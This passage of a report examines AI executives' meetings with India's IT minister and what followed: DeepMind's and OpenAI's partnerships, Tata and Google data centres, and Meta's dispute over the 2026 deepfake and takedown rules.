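Hassabis talked about AI risk more directly in interviews than on stage. He told the BBC that more research on the threats "needs to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted "smart regulation" of the real risks. The two risks he named were people using AI to do harm and developers losing control of systems as they become more powerful. When the BBC asked whether he could slow AI down to give experts more time, he said DeepMind had an important role but was "only one player in the ecosystem", according to MyJoyOnline, which republished the interview.

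In an interview with Bloomberg, Hassabis said existing institutions might not be strong enough for what was coming. Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* reports that he said AI would cross borders, so there had to be some international cooperation, "or maybe at least minimum standards" for how companies deploy it. He did not say what the standards should require or who would enforce them.

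Even this modest proposal faced opposition at the summit, where Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Without the United States, international standards would not bind most of the leading AI companies, including Google.

In *AI is a Huge Opportunity for India's Youth*, Hassabis told Outlook Business that India's approach to technology and AI had been "very sensible". India then had no AI law and did not plan one, so this was easy for the head of an AI company to say. It is hard to tell how much he meant by it, because he did not name a policy.

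Five months later, in a manifesto published on 14 July, he made a much more detailed proposal. He called for a watchdog that could screen the world's most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. AI companies would pay for it, technical experts would staff it, and it would answer to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He called the cyber risks of the day "warning shots" and said that within 18 months such capabilities and worse ones could be in open-source models that no government could control.

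The July plan specifies who would set the standards and what would happen if a model failed, both of which Hassabis had left open in New Delhi. It also addresses American opposition by putting the United States in charge. Hassabis had praised the summits as places where all countries could talk about AI, and India had wanted poorer countries to have more say. A body that answers to Washington might make AI safer for Indians, but their government would probably have little control over it.

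### The partnership with Indian institutions

DeepMind announced its partnership on 18 February in a post by Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli (2026), *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education*. The partnership was part of the company's National Partnerships for AI programme, which gives governments wider access to its models. DeepMind already had similar arrangements with the United States and Britain.

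The announcement combined new work with government bodies, a deal with a private publisher and grants from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

| Partner or programme | What DeepMind and Google offered | Scale or sum |
|---|---|---|
| Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), a government funder of research | Access to AI models for science, hackathons, training and mentoring | No figure given |
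| Atal Tinkering Labs, government-backed school workshops | Help with robotics and coding lessons, and an AI assistant for students | The labs serve more than 10,000 schools and 11 million students |
| PM Publishers, a private textbook company | QR codes in books that open a Gemini assistant on the subject | 2 million books, over 250 titles, 2,000 schools |
| Indic Language Technologies Research Hub at IIT Bombay | A founding grant, and work on Indian languages in AI | $2 million |
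| Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Science | Grants, with engineering help for the winners | $30 million, open to applicants worldwide |

The scientific models were the most distinctive part of the offer. AlphaGenome helps researchers understand how DNA mutations affect the way genes work. AI Co-scientist is a group of AI agents that acts as a research collaborator, and Earth AI is a set of models for tasks such as environmental monitoring and disaster response. DeepMind said more than 180,000 researchers in India were already using AlphaFold, which gave it reason to expect interest in these models.

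Researchers and charities anywhere could apply for the $30 million, so none of it was guaranteed to India. Google.org's $2 million was specifically for an Indian institution, IIT Bombay, but DeepMind described it as a recent contribution, so it had been made before the announcement. DeepMind did not put a value on its work with ANRF or the school labs. It also did not say how long the partnership would last, how many scientists would get access to the models, or whether they would have to pay later.

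Some of the other work in the post was even older. Indian organisations were already using Google's agricultural models, and DeepMind had recently announced a collaboration with Open Climate Fix to forecast wind and solar power for India's electricity grid. In a test, adding DeepMind's weather model made the wind forecasts up to 8% more accurate.

DeepMind cited early results from a randomised study at a school in Lucknow, where teachers of students aged about 13 to 15 were using a Gemini learning feature in maths. In almost three-quarters of conversations, students were trying to understand something rather than just get a quick answer. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they learned more maths than they would have without the tool.

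The partnership followed the Davos meeting by about four weeks, which is very little time to arrange work with a research funder, a national school programme and a publisher. DeepMind had already formed similar partnerships in other countries, and neither ANRF nor the Atal programme belongs to Vaishnaw's ministry. He may have encouraged an agreement that was already being arranged, but nothing in either man's post or in DeepMind's announcement suggests that he started it.

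Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) cited the partnership, along with announcements by OpenAI and Nvidia, as evidence that the summit had become a showcase for American companies. Alexandra Reeves Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Axios that summits should not be "simply trade shows" and needed steps with "real accountability". DeepMind had set few targets that others could hold it to.

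### A pilot in 100 schools

The clearest product of the partnership so far is ATL Saathi, an assistant for teachers in the Atal Tinkering Labs. DeepMind developed it with the Atal Innovation Mission, the government programme that runs the labs. DeepMind launched a pilot in 100 schools on 14 July 2026 (Ajjarapu and Dhar, *Empowering India’s next generation of innovators with ATL Saathi*, 2026).

ATL Saathi is a web application that runs on Gemini. It gives teachers summaries, videos and quizzes for 12 core parts of the labs' curriculum, so they don't have to watch long training videos. For ten of these parts, it can also suggest projects suited to a class. If students bring their own idea, the teacher can ask it for assembly instructions, wiring diagrams and safety precautions. It initially supported eight languages.

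This seems a practical use of AI, particularly for a teacher who has a room full of electronics and little training in using them. But the pilot's 100 schools are less than 1% of those with a lab. The pilot also covers only part of what DeepMind promised in February, which was to help teachers and build an assistant for students. Ajjarapu and Dhar hoped that teachers would report less administrative work and more confidence, but they had no results at the launch.

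Progress on the rest of the partnership by late 2026 is less clear, including how many scientists had used DeepMind's models through ANRF and what they had done with them. This information would show whether the partnership had widened access to advanced AI, one of India's main aims for the summit.

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Hindustan Times' *Google stock falls 4% as Demis Hassabis steps down in DeepMind leadership* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory. Hassabis said AGI was "close at hand" and that the change would let him concentrate on its broader development, ANI reported in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). The agreements in India are with DeepMind and Google, so they don't depend on his staying in the job, but Indian officials who want to expand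 the school pilot will now deal with a laboratory under a different head.

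## Chris Lehane and Sam Altman of OpenAI

Vaishnaw's post about Hassabis also named Chris Lehane, who handles OpenAI's relations with governments as its chief global affairs officer. Lehane worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later ran policy at Airbnb. Of OpenAI's leaders, India presumably most wanted Sam Altman, the chief executive, at the summit. When Vaishnaw left for Davos, nobody had publicly confirmed that Altman would attend.

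### What OpenAI was offering governments

Lehane and George Osborne, a former British finance minister, spent the week in Davos pitching OpenAI for Countries to government officials, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. Eleven countries had signed up, each with a different deal. Estonia was putting ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, into its secondary schools. In Norway and the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centres, where it would be the first customer. A minister who wanted data centres, training and a prominent guest therefore had good reason to talk to Lehane's office.

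On 21 January, Osborne (2026) argued in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that some people were making full use of AI while everybody else was not, and that countries that let this gap grow risked falling behind in ways that would be hard to reverse. OpenAI sells AI and so has a commercial interest in wider use, but the argument was also close to what Vaishnaw was saying in Davos about spreading AI through the economy.

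Lehane told an interviewer in Davos that people and companies using AI effectively were seeing a sevenfold gain in productivity. In a talk at the New Delhi summit on 20 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Powering AI Global Leaders Session AI Impact Summit India* (2026), he said a power user probably delivered seven times the value of other employees. OpenAI's research found that "power users", those in the 95th percentile, used its advanced reasoning tools seven times as often as typical users. If Lehane's figures come from that research, he presented a difference in how often people use the tools as a difference in productivity.

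### The meeting with Vaishnaw

The minister's post, which Asianet Newsable carried, covers Hassabis and Lehane together throughout, so it does not show whether Vaishnaw and Lehane discussed anything specific to OpenAI, such as data centres or Altman's travel plans.

Tathya, a regional news site, went further. Its *Vaishnaw On AI Push* reports that the minister explained his five layers and India's subsidised computing power, and formally invited both men to the summit. Tathya cites no source for this, and its report reads like a press release. The invitation to Hassabis is also a little odd, since the organisers had announced him as a confirmed guest three weeks earlier. It may have been a courtesy, or Tathya may have reported a general encouragement to take part as a formal invitation.

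OpenAI does not seem to have published an account of the meeting. The closest source is Business Today's *Davos WEF 2026* (2026), an interview Lehane gave in Davos on 19 January, when the forum opened. He said India was "right at the top of our priority list" and would help define the next phase of AI. He did not mention Vaishnaw, whom he may not yet have met.

### How Altman's visit became firm

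Public reports of Altman's plans changed over about seven weeks:

- **29 December:** PTI's unnamed sources said after the ministry's briefing that Altman was widely expected.
- **By 25 January:** TechCrunch had reported that Altman planned to visit in mid-February and that OpenAI would hold closed-door meetings alongside the summit. The summit did not list him as a confirmed guest, according to Firstpost's *OpenAI CEO plans India visit as AI leaders converge* (2026).
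- **27 January:** Altman was still not a confirmed speaker. OpenAI was planning an invitation-only event for investors and senior executives in New Delhi on 19 February, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman plans India visit in mid-February as global AI leaders gather* (2026), which credits the broadcaster CNBC-TV18.
- **By 6 February:** The Free Press Journal (2026) had Altman fifth on a list of technology leaders who had confirmed, and sent readers to the summit's website for the full list.
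- **The week before the summit:** Altman wrote in a newspaper column that he would be in India the following week, as Eastern Mirror (2026) reported.
- **19 February:** Altman spoke at the summit and stood on stage with Modi and other executives, including Anthropic's Amodei, whom Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, show beside him.

The two January reports may have the same sources, since they share many details, including side events by Anthropic and Nvidia. If they were right about the official list, the organisers added Altman to it between 27 January and 6 February, soon after Vaishnaw met Lehane.

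The meeting in Davos may have persuaded Altman to come, but the order of events doesn't prove it. TechCrunch's report appeared within days of the meeting, and by then OpenAI was already arranging the trip and its own events. A chief executive's visit usually takes longer than that to organise. Altman had also met Vaishnaw on a previous trip, apparently in February 2025, to discuss India's plans for low-cost AI, according to Global Indian.

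There is a better case that Davos affected what Altman did once he was in New Delhi. In late January the reports said he would attend private meetings near the summit. By 6 February he was on the guest list, and he later appeared on the main stage. Vaishnaw's ministry ran the event, so he and Lehane could easily have agreed on the change in Davos, but an official could just as easily have arranged it by email the following week.

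The invitation might also have made a cancellation less likely. Altman had talked about returning to India later in 2025, after OpenAI announced an office in New Delhi, but Storyboard18 notes that he never made the trip. Being on the list did not guarantee attendance, since The Free Press Journal's version also included Gates and Huang, and neither appeared.

### What OpenAI wanted in India

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to send its chief executive. Altman wrote in his Times of India column that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, more than anywhere except the United States. The figure includes free and paying users, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026). Altman also said India had more student users than any other country.

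In his summit talk, Lehane gave a worldwide total of 800 million users, which would make about one in eight Indian. He also seemed to suggest that a third of the population used the tools regularly. That can't be right for India, where 100 million users are only about 7% of the population, so ChatGPT still had a lot of room to grow there. Lehane said in his Davos interview that OpenAI had grown two and a half times in India over the previous 12 months.

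Some of that growth came from OpenAI's recent offer to Indians of a free year of ChatGPT Go, a subscription that Lehane thought normally cost about $3.99 a month. Every answer uses computing power, so it is expensive to serve 100 million users who mostly pay nothing. Lehane told Business Today that OpenAI was testing advertisements to help fund free access.

OpenAI could also earn money in India by selling to companies there. Firstpost reported that it was recruiting in New Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru for enterprise sales, technical deployment and legal work on AI regulation. Its first employee in India, hired in April 2024 during the general election, was a head of government relations (Phartiyal, 2024).

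OpenAI was also looking at India as a possible base for computing infrastructure, TechCrunch's sources said. The company needed more computing capacity. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt data centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). In November it agreed to take 457 megawatts from TensorWave over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). (Companies measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.) The first stage of what OpenAI announced in New Delhi was 100 megawatts, 1% of the SB Energy campus. That is too small to do much for OpenAI's worldwide shortage, but it could be very useful for serving customers in India.

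### OpenAI for India

OpenAI launched its Indian programme at the summit on 18 February, the day before Altman spoke. *Introducing OpenAI for India* (OpenAI, 2026) names the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, as the programme's first partner. Under the agreement, OpenAI becomes the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of the group's IT company, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). OpenAI was already using this approach in Norway and the Emirates.

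TCS is to develop the first 100 megawatts in liquid-cooled centres with densely packed equipment, with an option to expand to one gigawatt, according to Indian Infrastructure's *OpenAI partners TCS to build 100 MW AI infrastructure in India* (2026). Each advanced chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 100 megawatts would run about 50,000 chips for a single customer, more than the 38,000 in the government's subsidised pool. OpenAI did not announce a price, an opening date or the length of the contract.

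Tata, in turn, plans to give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands of people at TCS. TCS also intends to make Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, standard across its software teams. These plans would make Tata one of OpenAI's largest corporate customers. OpenAI will also pay Tata for computing power, and the public terms don't show which company will pay the other more.

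OpenAI described the data centres as part of India's "sovereign AI infrastructure", and Axios called the whole project a sovereign AI programme. "Sovereign" has a looser meaning here than in Vaishnaw's sovereign models. The buildings would be in India and an Indian company would run them. Keeping data in the country would help customers comply with Indian rules, and the Tata Group expected the centres to suit government work especially, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business*. But the models would still belong to OpenAI, an American company. If Washington or OpenAI ever cut India off, the danger Vaishnaw had discussed on his panel, Tata would keep the data centre but lose OpenAI's models.

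The programme includes more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences. OpenAI named five of the institutions that would receive them: the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, Manipal Academy of Higher Education, the University of Petroleum and Energy Studies, and Pearl Academy. It did not say who would pay for the licences or how long they would last. TCS became the first organisation outside the United States to join OpenAI's certification scheme, which tests practical AI skills.

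Students who get licences may not learn much from them, a point Lehane made at the summit. He said Altman often guessed that about 20% of schoolchildren were excited to learn with AI, while perhaps 80% saw it as an easy way to get their homework done. If these guesses are even roughly right, the number of licences is a poor guide to what the programme will achieve.

Altman had hinted in his column at new partnerships with the Indian government. The Ahmedabad and New Delhi institutes are public, but OpenAI announced no agreement with Vaishnaw's ministry. The closest it came was at an event in New Delhi that week where Lehane appeared. According to NDTV, the discussion there included OpenAI's work, under government guidance, on models that speak 25 languages.

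OpenAI also said it would open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru later in the year, in addition to the one in New Delhi.

### The data centres in late 2026

The clearest sign of progress on the Tata side came on 5 September, when TCS said that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, Telangana, for a campus of up to one gigawatt. *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (Stan, 2026) reports that HyperVault and its partners would commit 700 billion rupees, about $7.4 billion. A gigawatt of AI computing generally costs several times as much once chips are included, so the sum probably covers buildings, power and cooling, with customers or partners supplying the processors.

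The campus and OpenAI's option both have an upper limit of one gigawatt, and they may be the same project. TCS described the campus as serving "frontier AI companies" and large cloud providers, without naming OpenAI, and said it would build in phases as customers asked for capacity, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). OpenAI's first 100 megawatts could be there or at another site. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad*, gives a target of June 2028 for the campus to open. If OpenAI's capacity depends on the campus, it will arrive more than two years after the announcement.

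The campus is connected to Davos through Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, not through Vaishnaw. The project took shape after Reddy met the chairman of Tata Sons, N. Chandrasekaran, there in January 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026). Telangana then competed with five other states for it. State politicians, too, like to take credit for investment, but Reddy's meeting is linked to a named project, while Vaishnaw's meeting with Lehane is not.

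In October, TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, told Business Standard that the company was "making progress on HyperVault" but gave no details (*No impact of Tata Sons board tussle on TCS*, 2026). There seem to be no public figures for how much capacity OpenAI was using in India by then, how many TCS employees had ChatGPT Enterprise, or how many students had taken up the licences.

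## Joel Kaplan of Meta and the talks on deepfakes

Joel Kaplan manages Meta's relations with governments as its chief global affairs officer. He was a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House, joined Facebook in 2011 and took his current job in early 2025. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so India's rules about what people can post online matter more to it than to most companies. News reports of his meeting with Vaishnaw in Davos were about the safety of social media users and did not mention an invitation to the summit.

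Vaishnaw announced his meetings with Kaplan and IBM's chief executive in the same post. According to the ANI report in The Tribune, the discussions covered protecting users from deepfakes, such as realistic fake videos of politicians, and other AI-generated content. Meta briefed Vaishnaw on its efforts, but ANI did not describe them or report whether he had asked for more.

Kaplan publicly praised India's approach to regulation on 21 January, telling Moneycontrol that the country wanted to encourage growth and was not copying Europe's stricter rules, according to Storyboard18 (2026). He described India's data protection framework as consultative and carefully developed. Like Hassabis, he thought India should build applications on existing AI models. Meta had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Vaishnaw, the minister who regulated it. Kaplan said the company had more than a billion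 monthly users in India across its three main apps, more than in any other country, and that he expected small businesses there to be early customers for its AI tools.

### The rules on synthetic content

When the two men met, Vaishnaw's ministry had published its deepfake rules only in draft. The draft came out on 22 October 2025, with comments due by 6 November, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases draft IT Rules; targets deepfakes, synthetic content* (2025). The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, about three weeks after Davos, and they took effect on 20 February, during the summit.

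The table compares the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* with the final rules.

| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information that someone creates or alters by computer so that it reasonably appears authentic | Realistic audio, images and video of people or events, with exemptions |
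| Label | At least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of the audio | Clear and prominent, with no minimum size |
| Duties of large platforms | Ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and label it | The same |
| Deadline for obeying a removal order | No change from the existing 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Copies of content already removed | No change | Platforms must find and block exact copies automatically |

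The three-hour deadline runs from a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. Platforms have two hours to act on a user's complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary of the ministry's guidance. The day after issuing the rules, the ministry explained that educational material and technical edits that do not misrepresent anything do not need labels (India TV, 2026).

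Meta's comments on the draft do not appear to be public, so it is unclear which changes the company requested. The final rules gave platforms a narrower definition and a more flexible label, but also a removal deadline one-twelfth as long. "This rule was never in consultation," an unnamed social media executive said of the deadline, according to PPC Land. The draft supports that complaint, since it contained nothing about faster removal. Platforms then had ten days to prepare.

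Kaplan may have raised the draft in Davos, but no account of the meeting mentions it. The ministry could easily have relaxed the labelling requirement because of comments it received in November. If Kaplan asked for lenient rules, he seems to have had limited success, given the three-hour deadline. The deadline also fits poorly with his praise for India's consultative approach.

### Alexandr Wang at the summit

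Meta's main representative in New Delhi was Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The Free Press Journal's list of 20 guests included him second, after Bill Gates, but did not include Kaplan.

On 18 February, Wang called India a "very positive case study" in AI and said it had more consumer AI start-ups than the United States, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). His keynote the next day was mostly about "personal superintelligence", Meta's term for an AI assistant that knows a user's goals and helps with them. He also announced that Meta would release new AI models that year, the first within a couple of months, and that it was supplying datasets in ten major Indian languages through a government platform, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026). The platform appears in the transcript as "AI Coach", presumably a mishearing of AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's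 collection of datasets.

Wang also asked governments to avoid "patchworks of inconsistent regulations". He did not mention deepfakes or India's new rules, which were to take effect the next day. He expected listeners to doubt that Meta would develop AI responsibly, and told them to trust its incentives, because people would stop using an unsafe assistant and Meta would lose business to competitors.

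That argument may be fair for an assistant that people choose for themselves, but it doesn't work well for deepfakes. The person in a fake video did not choose to be in it and cannot make it disappear by leaving Instagram. Other users may enjoy the video and share it, which is good for Meta's business. So a government might reasonably want a rule even in a competitive market.

At the roundtable with Modi that afternoon, Vaishnaw called on the executives one by one. Wang told the prime minister that Meta wanted to provide AI tools to the tens of millions of small businesses using its apps in India, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). He also offered to help the government reach citizens through WhatsApp, as it already did in the state of Andhra Pradesh. He announced no sum of money for India in either speech.

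Rob Sherman, a less senior Meta executive who heads the company's AI policy, did discuss the new rules. He told reporters at the summit on the Tuesday of summit week that "three hours is going to be really challenging", though Meta would comply with Indian law, according to TelecomLive's *Meta calls three-hour takedown deadline unrealistic*. Vaishnaw said at the summit the same day that Meta, YouTube, X and Netflix had to operate within India's constitutional framework, according to Reuters' *India tells global tech platforms to follow constitution after tougher content rules* (2026).

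### The August summons

Kaplan and Vaishnaw met again in August, after Meta briefly restricted a video that Modi had posted on Facebook and the government summoned the company. A parliamentary committee warned that Meta could lose its "safe harbour" unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Safe harbour protects a platform from legal liability for what its users post. Without it, Meta could face lawsuits or prosecution over Indian users' posts.

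Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg apologised for the removal of Modi's video and for deepfakes and child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms. Kaplan led a team to New Delhi, where Vaishnaw questioned them on 5 and 6 August about Meta's recommendation algorithms and its compliance with Indian law. Technical talks followed on 7 August.

Almost all that is known about these talks comes from unnamed government sources, who told the news agency PTI that officials had asked why unlabelled AI-generated videos were still visible and why harmful fakes kept reappearing after being flagged. Meta admitted there were "serious issues" and promised to work on them, according to PTI's *Govt holds technical talks with Meta over deepfakes, harmful AI content* (2026). If the sources are right, Meta was still not labelling AI videos reliably more than five months after the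 rules took effect.

Officials also questioned whether Meta deserved safe harbour, the legal protection for intermediaries, which carry other people's material. According to IANS's *Govt asks Meta to curb deepfakes and harmful AI-generated content* (2026), government sources argued that a company acts more like a publisher when it uses algorithms to determine who sees what and promotes posts for payment. The argument has some merit, since recommendations can bring an obscure fake to millions of people. But nearly every large social network recommends posts, so the argument would threaten safe harbour for all of them, and companies facing that much liability would probably delete far more material.

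The government seems to have recognized that risk, at least in the case of Modi's deleted post. It wanted people to review sensitive cases because automated systems could mistake real videos for fakes, according to Outlook Business (2026). Later in August it warned Meta that removing posts by keyword could also remove legitimate ones, according to Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). Yet the ministry's rules had made automated blocking compulsory and cut the time for considering an order to three hours.

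### Five million blocked items

Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). Meta attributed the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies" and said it did not reflect more government orders.

Government figures are consistent with that. Agencies sent about 298,000 links to all platforms between March and July through Sahyog, the government's online portal for removal requests. Even if every link had led to a Meta app, the total would be about 5% of the number Meta restricted, although the two periods do not match exactly.

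The 5.44 million is a poor measure of how well India is dealing with deepfakes. The duty to block copies applies to anything that an official or court has had removed as unlawful, whether or not it was made with AI, so a genuine news photograph counts the same as a fake sex video. There seem to be no public figures for how many of the items were deepfakes, how many deepfakes Meta missed, or how many people saw one before it was removed. In October, Vaishnaw was still calling deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said they were becoming harder to recognise, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

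There is more evidence that the system blocks things it shouldn't. On 25 November, Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated-blocking rule. In his petition, which names Meta and Vaishnaw's ministry among the respondents, he alleges that between 29 September and 23 November Meta blocked birthday greetings, tributes and wedding invitations whose only common feature was the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. Meta later restored some of the posts.

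*Congress party sues Meta and Indian government over automated takedowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta's executives told Congress leaders the removals related to AI-generated content. That doesn't easily explain the removal of ordinary birthday greetings. The system may match pictures rather than whole posts, so that an order against one post with a particular photograph of Gandhi would also catch a greeting that used it. But this wouldn't explain the removal of posts that had only his name in common with the post named in the order.

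Congress is a political party with elections approaching, and the court has not yet ruled on its claims, but others have complained too. LiveLaw, a legal news site, brought its own challenge after Instagram removed its videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and Instagram restricted political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account for several weeks, Sinha reports. Meta opposed the Congress petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January.

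More human review would help with some of these mistakes, and Meta could afford it. If nearly all the restrictions in the first half of the year came after 20 February, there were about 40,000 a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take around 170 people working eight-hour shifts. But reviewers could correct only false matches. They would still have to block an exact copy of a banned video, even if someone had reposted it to criticise it or the original order was a mistake.

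### Can one minister be both host and regulator?

Vaishnaw's ministry writes the rules for Meta and also organised the summit at which Wang spoke. This arrangement has practical advantages. A minister needs to know what detection tools can do before he requires them, and the companies hold much of that knowledge. He also needs to deal with people who can change a product, and Kaplan has more authority than a local compliance officer. Vaishnaw courted Meta but still tightened the rules six days before the summit. Meta has so many users in India that it could hardly stay away, and it still sent its chief AI officer.

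There is little evidence that Vaishnaw went easy on Meta to win investment or famous guests. The ministry relaxed the labelling requirement but made the removal deadline much stricter, and Meta pledged no money at the summit that might look like payment for a favour. Still, the Davos talks were private, so outsiders cannot check whether the two men discussed a concession.

The greater danger is that Meta will try too hard to please the government. Under the rules, a platform risks losing its safe harbour if it fails to remove unlawful content, but not if it removes too much in trying to comply. In August, after Meta wrongly restricted the prime minister's video, its chief executive had to apologise and Kaplan had to fly to New Delhi. Meta also blocked posts about the leader of the opposition, but the party that complained could only protest and sue, not take away Meta's legal protection.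 A cautious company would learn to worry more about mistakes that affect the government than about those that affect the opposition, even if no official asked it to.

Some critics think officials did more or less ask. The Hindu's August editorial *Internet unbound* (2026) argued that the government was barely hiding its wish for Meta to suppress posts about protests, and that removal notices had already erased some of the best-known posts. During the summit, Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a policy research group, had told Murali Krishnan that the shorter deadlines would lead to more removals, as they certainly did, and harm Indians' rights.

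Vaishnaw could continue to court technology companies without these problems if someone outside the government approved removal orders, or if people whose posts were removed had a quick way to challenge the orders. India's older blocking law has some protection of this kind. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2015 partly because the government had to give written reasons and let affected speakers be heard.

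## Google Cloud and IBM: data centres and chips

Vaishnaw's talks with Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud and Arvind Krishna of IBM were mainly about India's aim to build a very large data centre and, eventually, advanced chips. Google Cloud rents computing power and AI services to other organisations. Google had promised the data centre three months before Davos, and work on it has begun. IBM's role in the chips is much less clearly defined.

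### A promise from October 2025

In October 2025 Google said it would spend about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030 on its first AI hub in India, in Visakhapatnam (Vizag), a port in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* describes a "gigawatt-scale" data centre, new energy sources and a landing point for international subsea cables. The $15 billion was probably part of the $70 billion that Vaishnaw said in Davos was already committed.

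Two Indian companies, AdaniConneX and Nxtra by Airtel, will construct the buildings and the infrastructure connecting them, and Google will run its AI services there, according to Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub* (2026).

Kurian and Vaishnaw both attended the October announcement, which Google made in New Delhi at a preliminary event for the AI Impact Summit, TradeArabia reports. The hub had therefore been agreed, and the two men had met, before Davos. On 20 January Vaishnaw posted that Google was strengthening its commitment to India, but the examples Republic Bharat gives are the same $15 billion project and unspecified partnerships with start-ups.

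The meeting could still have been useful, because a company that has announced a data centre needs land, power and permits from governments for years afterwards. In October, Vaishnaw had also asked Google to help retrain workers, develop an internet hub in the Andaman Islands and lay a cable from Vizag to Sittwe in Myanmar, according to APAC Media (2025). He could have repeated these requests at Davos, though there is no public account of him doing so. Google has since announced several training programmes, but the cable routes it published in February include neither the Andamans nor Sittwe.

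A later request went better. At the groundbreaking ceremony in April, Vaishnaw appealed to Google and other companies to make servers, GPU systems and memory chips in India (News On AIR, 2026). On 1 December, Google and the Andhra Pradesh government announced a plant in Vizag that will assemble complete racks of AI computers (The New Indian Express, *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure*, 2026). That meets only part of the request, since the chips will presumably come from abroad. Vaishnaw may have helped bring this about, but Google also benefits from having hardware assembled near where it will use it.

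### Pichai and the cables

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke at the summit's opening ceremony on 19 February. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) recalled passing through Vizag by train as a student, when it was a "quiet and modest coastal city". Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that he also met Vaishnaw at the summit to discuss data centres, research and AI standards.

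In December, neither S. Krishnan nor PTI's sources named Pichai as a guest, so Kurian could have taken an invitation back to him from Davos. But Google had already hosted a pre-summit event and was making its largest investment in India to date, so Pichai had plenty of reason to come anyway.

The day before his speech, Google announced America-India Connect, a plan for new fibre-optic cables. Quigley (2026), in *Announcing America-India Connect and new investments to advance global AI access*, describes three new undersea paths from India:

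- **Vizag and Chennai to South Africa**, where other cables continue around Africa to the American east coast.
- **Vizag to Singapore**, with a connection through Australia to the American west coast.
- **Mumbai to Western Australia**, with another connection across the South Pacific to the American west coast.

The new paths should make India's internet more reliable, because traffic can take another route when one fails. International cables already land in Mumbai and Chennai, and Google's existing corridor from Mumbai to the American east coast runs through the Red Sea, where several cables have been damaged in recent years.

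Pichai spoke of "four new systems" between the United States and India. Quigley's post more precisely describes three new paths and four longer routes that combine those paths with other cables. Some coverage also made the announcement sound like new money. News On AIR's *Google Announces $15 Billion ‘America-India Connect’ Subsea Cable Initiative* (2026) applied the October figure of $15 billion to the cables, but that figure covers the whole hub. Google gave no separate price for the cables.

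In a smaller announcement, Google Cloud said it would use AI to make courses on iGOT Karmayogi, the Indian government's online training platform for more than 20 million public servants, easier to search and to offer them in more than 18 Indian languages. Google Cloud is the platform's main cloud provider.

### Cleared land in Vizag

Construction officially began on 28 April 2026 at Tarluvada, one of three campuses, with Vaishnaw present. Google did not list Kurian among the dignitaries present, but he contributed a statement about a "shared vision with the Indian government". The state has allocated around 600 acres across Tarluvada, Rambilli and Adavivaram, according to Outlook Business' *Google Bets Big on India for AI, Servers and Drone Manufacturing*.

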